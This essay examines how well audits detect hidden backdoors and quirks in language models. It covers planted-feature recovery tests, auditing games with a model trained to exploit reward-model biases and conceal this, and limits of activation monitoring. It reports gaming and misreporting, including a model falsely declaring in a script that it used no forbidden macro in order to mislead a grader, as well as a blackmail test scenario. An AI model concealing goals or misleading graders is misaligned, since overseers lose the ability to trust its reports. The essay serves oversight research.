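Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that better monitoring of activations has become more urgent at Anthropic because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

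This trend could weaken any system whose second check is a language model reading the transcript. In the example with 100 real events, the probe flags 95. If the second check's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the two checks together would catch about 48 events instead of 86.

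## Testing the search with planted features

When auditors find one backdoor, that doesn't show how many others they missed. To measure how much a search misses, someone has to plant known features, have a separate team search without knowing where the features are, and count how many the team finds. Biologists do something equivalent when they add known cells to a sample.

### Dilution series and cell mixtures

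In a dilution series, a laboratory might start by mixing leukaemic cells into healthy marrow at 1%. It then mixes one part of this mixture with nine parts healthy marrow to get 0.1%, and repeats the step to get 0.01% and 0.001%. A million cells from each mixture would contain about 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 leukaemic cells, respectively. The laboratory runs the whole test on every mixture and on healthy marrow alone, and records the lowest level it can detect.

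The ten-marker leukaemia test detected the disease in all three mixtures at 0.01%, but a test that caught only 37% of such samples would still detect all three about one time in twenty.

Sequencing laboratories often mix cell lines instead. *Massively parallel digital transcriptional profiling of single cells* describes 12 samples that combined two human lines, 293T and Jurkat, at five ratios. The two are easy to tell apart because 293T cells express the gene XIST and Jurkat cells express CD3D. The equal mixture produced two clusters of equal size, with a few probable doublets between them that expressed both genes. The clusters also had the expected proportions in the sample with 1% 293T cells, and samples of a single line did not split in two.

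This shows that the machine captures rare cells in proportion to their number. It is weaker evidence that an algorithm would detect them, because the researchers ran principal component analysis on all the samples pooled, including those in which both cell lines were common. In the 1% sample alone, the difference between the lines would have added much less to the variance.

Jindal and colleagues used the equal mixture to test FiRE, which scores each cell by how few others resemble it. Genetic variants identified each cell's line, so they could check the results against nearly certain labels. They then used software to remove Jurkat cells from the data, leaving proportions between 0.5% and 5%. At every proportion, FiRE had a higher F1 score than GiniClust, RaceID and local outlier factor, a general-purpose method.

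*MicroCellClust* introduced another algorithm and tested it on the same two lines, with datasets of only 50 to 1,000 cells. The algorithm's average F1 score was at least 90% for every combination of size and rarity, while algorithms designed for large datasets did poorly on 200 cells or fewer. *CellBRF* used the same mixture to compare ways of choosing genes. Several papers share this easy test, and good results on it may not carry over to harder ones, such as the REACH test on which FiRE did little better than chance.

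Removing cells in software is easy and exact, but it tests only the algorithm. A physical mixture also tests the laboratory work, including whether the rare cells survive preparation.

Fa and colleagues varied both the number of cells and the strength of the signal. To vary the signal, they kept the rare type at about 1% and changed how many genes distinguished it from the common type. They also ran RareQ on fairly uniform data with no rare type, and it tended not to report one. But in data that differed only by batch, it could report false rare types unless the researchers corrected for the batches first.

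### The same test for a model

The following design applies these ideas to models by analogy, and its results are invented to show the arithmetic.

One team trains 100 copies of a model, each to respond to a different trigger with a different behaviour. It inserts the triggers into the text that a second team will search. Twenty triggers appear at each of five rates, from one document in 1,000 to one in 10 million. The first team also fine-tunes 30 copies in the same way on harmless data. The second team receives all 130 models without knowing which are clean. With a fixed budget, it runs the whole search, from sampling text to switching latents off, and submits its findings before seeing the answers. A finding counts only if the reported latent or neuron fires on new prompts containing the trigger but not on the same prompts without it, and if switching it off stops the behaviour.

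Suppose the search covers 10 million documents and needs five that contain a feature in order to identify it:

| Firing rate per document | Expected documents with the feature | Chance of at least five | Found, out of 20 | Sensitivity, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10,000 | about 100% | 20 | at least 86% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | about 100% | 20 | at least 86% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | about 100% | 17 | at least 66% |
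| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 97% | 6 | at least 14% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.4% | 0 | at most 14% |

A recovery curve plots the share of planted features found against their firing rate. The auditor can read the limit of detection from this curve. Here the limit is a firing rate of 10⁻⁴ if the auditor requires a sensitivity of 86%.

The 86% comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. A search with sensitivity s finds all twenty planted features with probability s²⁰, which is 5% when s is 0.861 and less when s is lower. To support a sensitivity of at least 95%, the search would have to find 59 out of 59 planted features, or 92 out of 93.

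Comparing the third and fourth columns helps to show which step failed. At 10⁻⁷, the text contained too few examples. At 10⁻⁶, it nearly always contained enough, yet the search found only 6 of the 20 features, so the problem was in a later step. The SAE may have had no latent for the other 14, or a correction for multiple tests may have rejected them. If recovery levelled off at 80% even for common features, the search would not reach 95% at any frequency, so it would have no 95% limit of detection.

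The auditor uses the 30 clean models to measure how often the search produces false finds. If none of them produces one, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of clean models would produce one. If the clean models average half a false find each, and the other 100 models do too, the search would produce about 65 false finds across all 130 models, compared with 63 real ones.

Some planted triggers should not appear in the search text, because a competent attacker would choose a trigger that doesn't. Only methods that compare weights or generate new inputs would have a realistic chance of finding these.

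### Artificial data with known features

Synthetic SAE benchmarks are easier to run because they replace the model's activations with sums of known feature directions. Researchers can then count every missed feature and every latent that matches no known feature. But the rarest features in SynthSAEBench's standard dataset have a base rate of one in 2,000 samples, so the dataset covers only the most frequent end of the range above.

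Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data with features more than 100 times rarer, but their SAEs recovered hardly any features except the most common. A recovery curve for these SAEs would therefore fall close to zero well before the rarest features.

Poor results on such data are more informative than good ones, because the data fit the SAE assumption that activations are sums of separate directions, and real activations may not. The data also include no behaviour to switch off, so these benchmarks test the dictionary but not the rest of the search.

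### Auditing games

In 2025, Anthropic tested whole investigations by giving a deliberately flawed model to teams that did not know what was wrong with it. Anthropic had first trained the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about a study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Objectives*, a summary of the work, reports that the model also exploited biases that its training had not directly reinforced, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from the reward model.

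Three of the four teams found this goal. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), their method of describing activations in words. They chose this model because it did not know about the original game. The auditor's tools varied between runs and included conversation with the target, an SAE, an NLA and a search of the training data. It won if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

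In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

Access to training data changed the results considerably. Auditors who could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no advantage. Auditors with the complete training data did worse because they looked mainly at data from the later stages, and the NLA did help them.

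SAEs did not reliably help in any version. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. In an earlier automated audit, an SAE was useful when its training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that such an SAE works partly as a search engine for incriminating data. They trained both the SAEs and the NLA on general text, but the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model and so already contained some of its knowledge.

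The scoring rule may have favoured the NLA somewhat. The researchers found that the earlier rule gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to correct this. They adjusted the automated grader until it agreed with their own verdicts on 22 reports, then froze it before scoring all the runs.

A win rate of 12% could still be useful if audits are cheap enough to repeat. Twenty independent audits would have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct report. A correct report would be hard to recognise among the others, though, because NLA descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims which recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Every run examined the same flawed model, so the win rates do not show how often the auditor would report a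 flaw in a model without one.

Another experiment in the same work did use something like blank samples, which were 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work. The researchers described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a suspicion of being tested. They flagged 2 of the 50 ordinary transcripts, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of the transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts.

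The NLA also missed cases in one of those tests. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the written text alone did. The 50 tokens were seldom in the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion.

These games provide little evidence about rare features, because any request for a recipe could bring out the planted habit and the hard part was explaining the habit. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so covering the 3 million tokens needed for a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million feature would take about 1.5 billion tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put a backdoor's trigger into words.

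### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

A test with planted features is misleading if natural flaws are harder to find, and there are reasons to expect that they are. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces on unrelated text, and Anthropic warned that its sleeper agents might have been easy to detect because of how it made them.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the planting method matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often.

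In their most realistic method, the researchers recreated a stage of the model's original training called direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They altered some of the pairs to favour the quirk. The other methods added the quirk to a finished model, using example conversations, synthetic documents or more preference pairs. The researchers made another 96 models by distillation, in which a model without the quirk learns from the answers of one that has it.

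They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered pairs in the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation from directly trained models, all methods | 16.3% |
| Distillation from models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
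| Distillation from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

An auditor who tested only one kind of model could therefore report a success rate several times higher or lower than an auditor who tested another kind. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the quirk, the detection tool and the base model. For the one quirk the researchers checked, changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps were not random noise. The strongest results generally required a clean model for comparison. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

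Mixing unrelated text into the training data, a proposed remedy for quirks being too easy to detect, was unreliable. Earlier work had found that it made quirks harder to detect. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the oracle's accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

Their models had only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception. A quirk that is harder to find is not necessarily more natural. Altering the original training data imitates how a flaw might arise by accident, but distillation was mainly a way to produce equally difficult cases with fewer resources. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies realism directly, using models with planted flaws in medical advice. Its measures of realism correlated with audit results, but the experiments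 did not show that realism caused the differences in those results. Developers could also optimise for these measures and produce models that score well without being realistic.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) explains that the models in AuditBench, which have hidden quirks, get a second round of training to make the quirks harder to audit. Flaws that arise by accident usually haven't been made harder to find in this way.

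Interpretability tools have also helped researchers investigate flaws that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it answered. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview wrote a script that used a forbidden macro and added a variable at the top stating that it had used none. In the NLA descriptions, this appeared as a trick to mislead a grader.

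In the first case, researchers had already noticed the strange answers, and the NLA helped explain them. Researchers also can't calculate sensitivity from successes like these, because nobody knows how many natural flaws remain undiscovered.

The best response is probably to plant features in many different ways and report the results for each method separately. If a search finds all ten features planted with one training method and none of the ten planted with another, the 50% average doesn't describe its performance on either group. If all twenty features were planted with a single method and the search finds every one, the result supports the 86% figure only for features planted with that method.

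### When the search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the search has sensitivity s and never reports a false find, the chance after an unsuccessful search is

0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9)

With a sensitivity of 86%, the chance falls from 10% to 1.5%. With a sensitivity of 15%, roughly the best result of the NLA auditors without training data, the chance falls only to 8.6%. If the search could not have found the backdoor at all, the chance stays at 10%.

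Sensitivity also depends on how rare the trigger is. Suppose half of the original 10% is for triggers that the search finds 95% of the time, and the other half is for triggers it never finds. An unsuccessful search then lowers the total to 5.5%, and about 95% of that is for the second kind. The auditor therefore has good reason to stop worrying about fairly common triggers, but almost no reason to worry less about the rarest ones.

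Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws a similar distinction. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that misalignment gets the most formal argument of the three kinds of catastrophic risk the report covers. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive (affecting the model's behaviour generally) is very unlikely to exist. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones and its alignment test results.

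Anthropic makes a different claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which would include the response to a rare trigger: "Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low." This can be true even if such misalignment exists. Anthropic argues separately that its safeguards, which include monitoring, sandboxes and systems that block dangerous actions, would probably prevent catastrophic harm from it. It also lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

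Low expected harm is easier to defend as a conclusion than absence, but it depends on more than the search. If an auditor has shown that misconduct occurs in fewer than one in a million transcripts, a billion similar tasks could still include up to 1,000 cases. If safeguards stopped 90% of them, up to 100 would remain, and the harm would depend on what the model could do in each. An attacker who knows the trigger could cause misconduct more often than that, so Anthropic makes a separate claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

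In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR made minor edits after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

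A review of a written argument can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't measure how many hidden flaws the developer's tests would miss. METR expects different terms for future work, after Anthropic announced that independent evaluators would get more access. An evaluator with such access could plant flaws in some copies of a model, mix those copies with clean ones and ask the developer to find the flaws.
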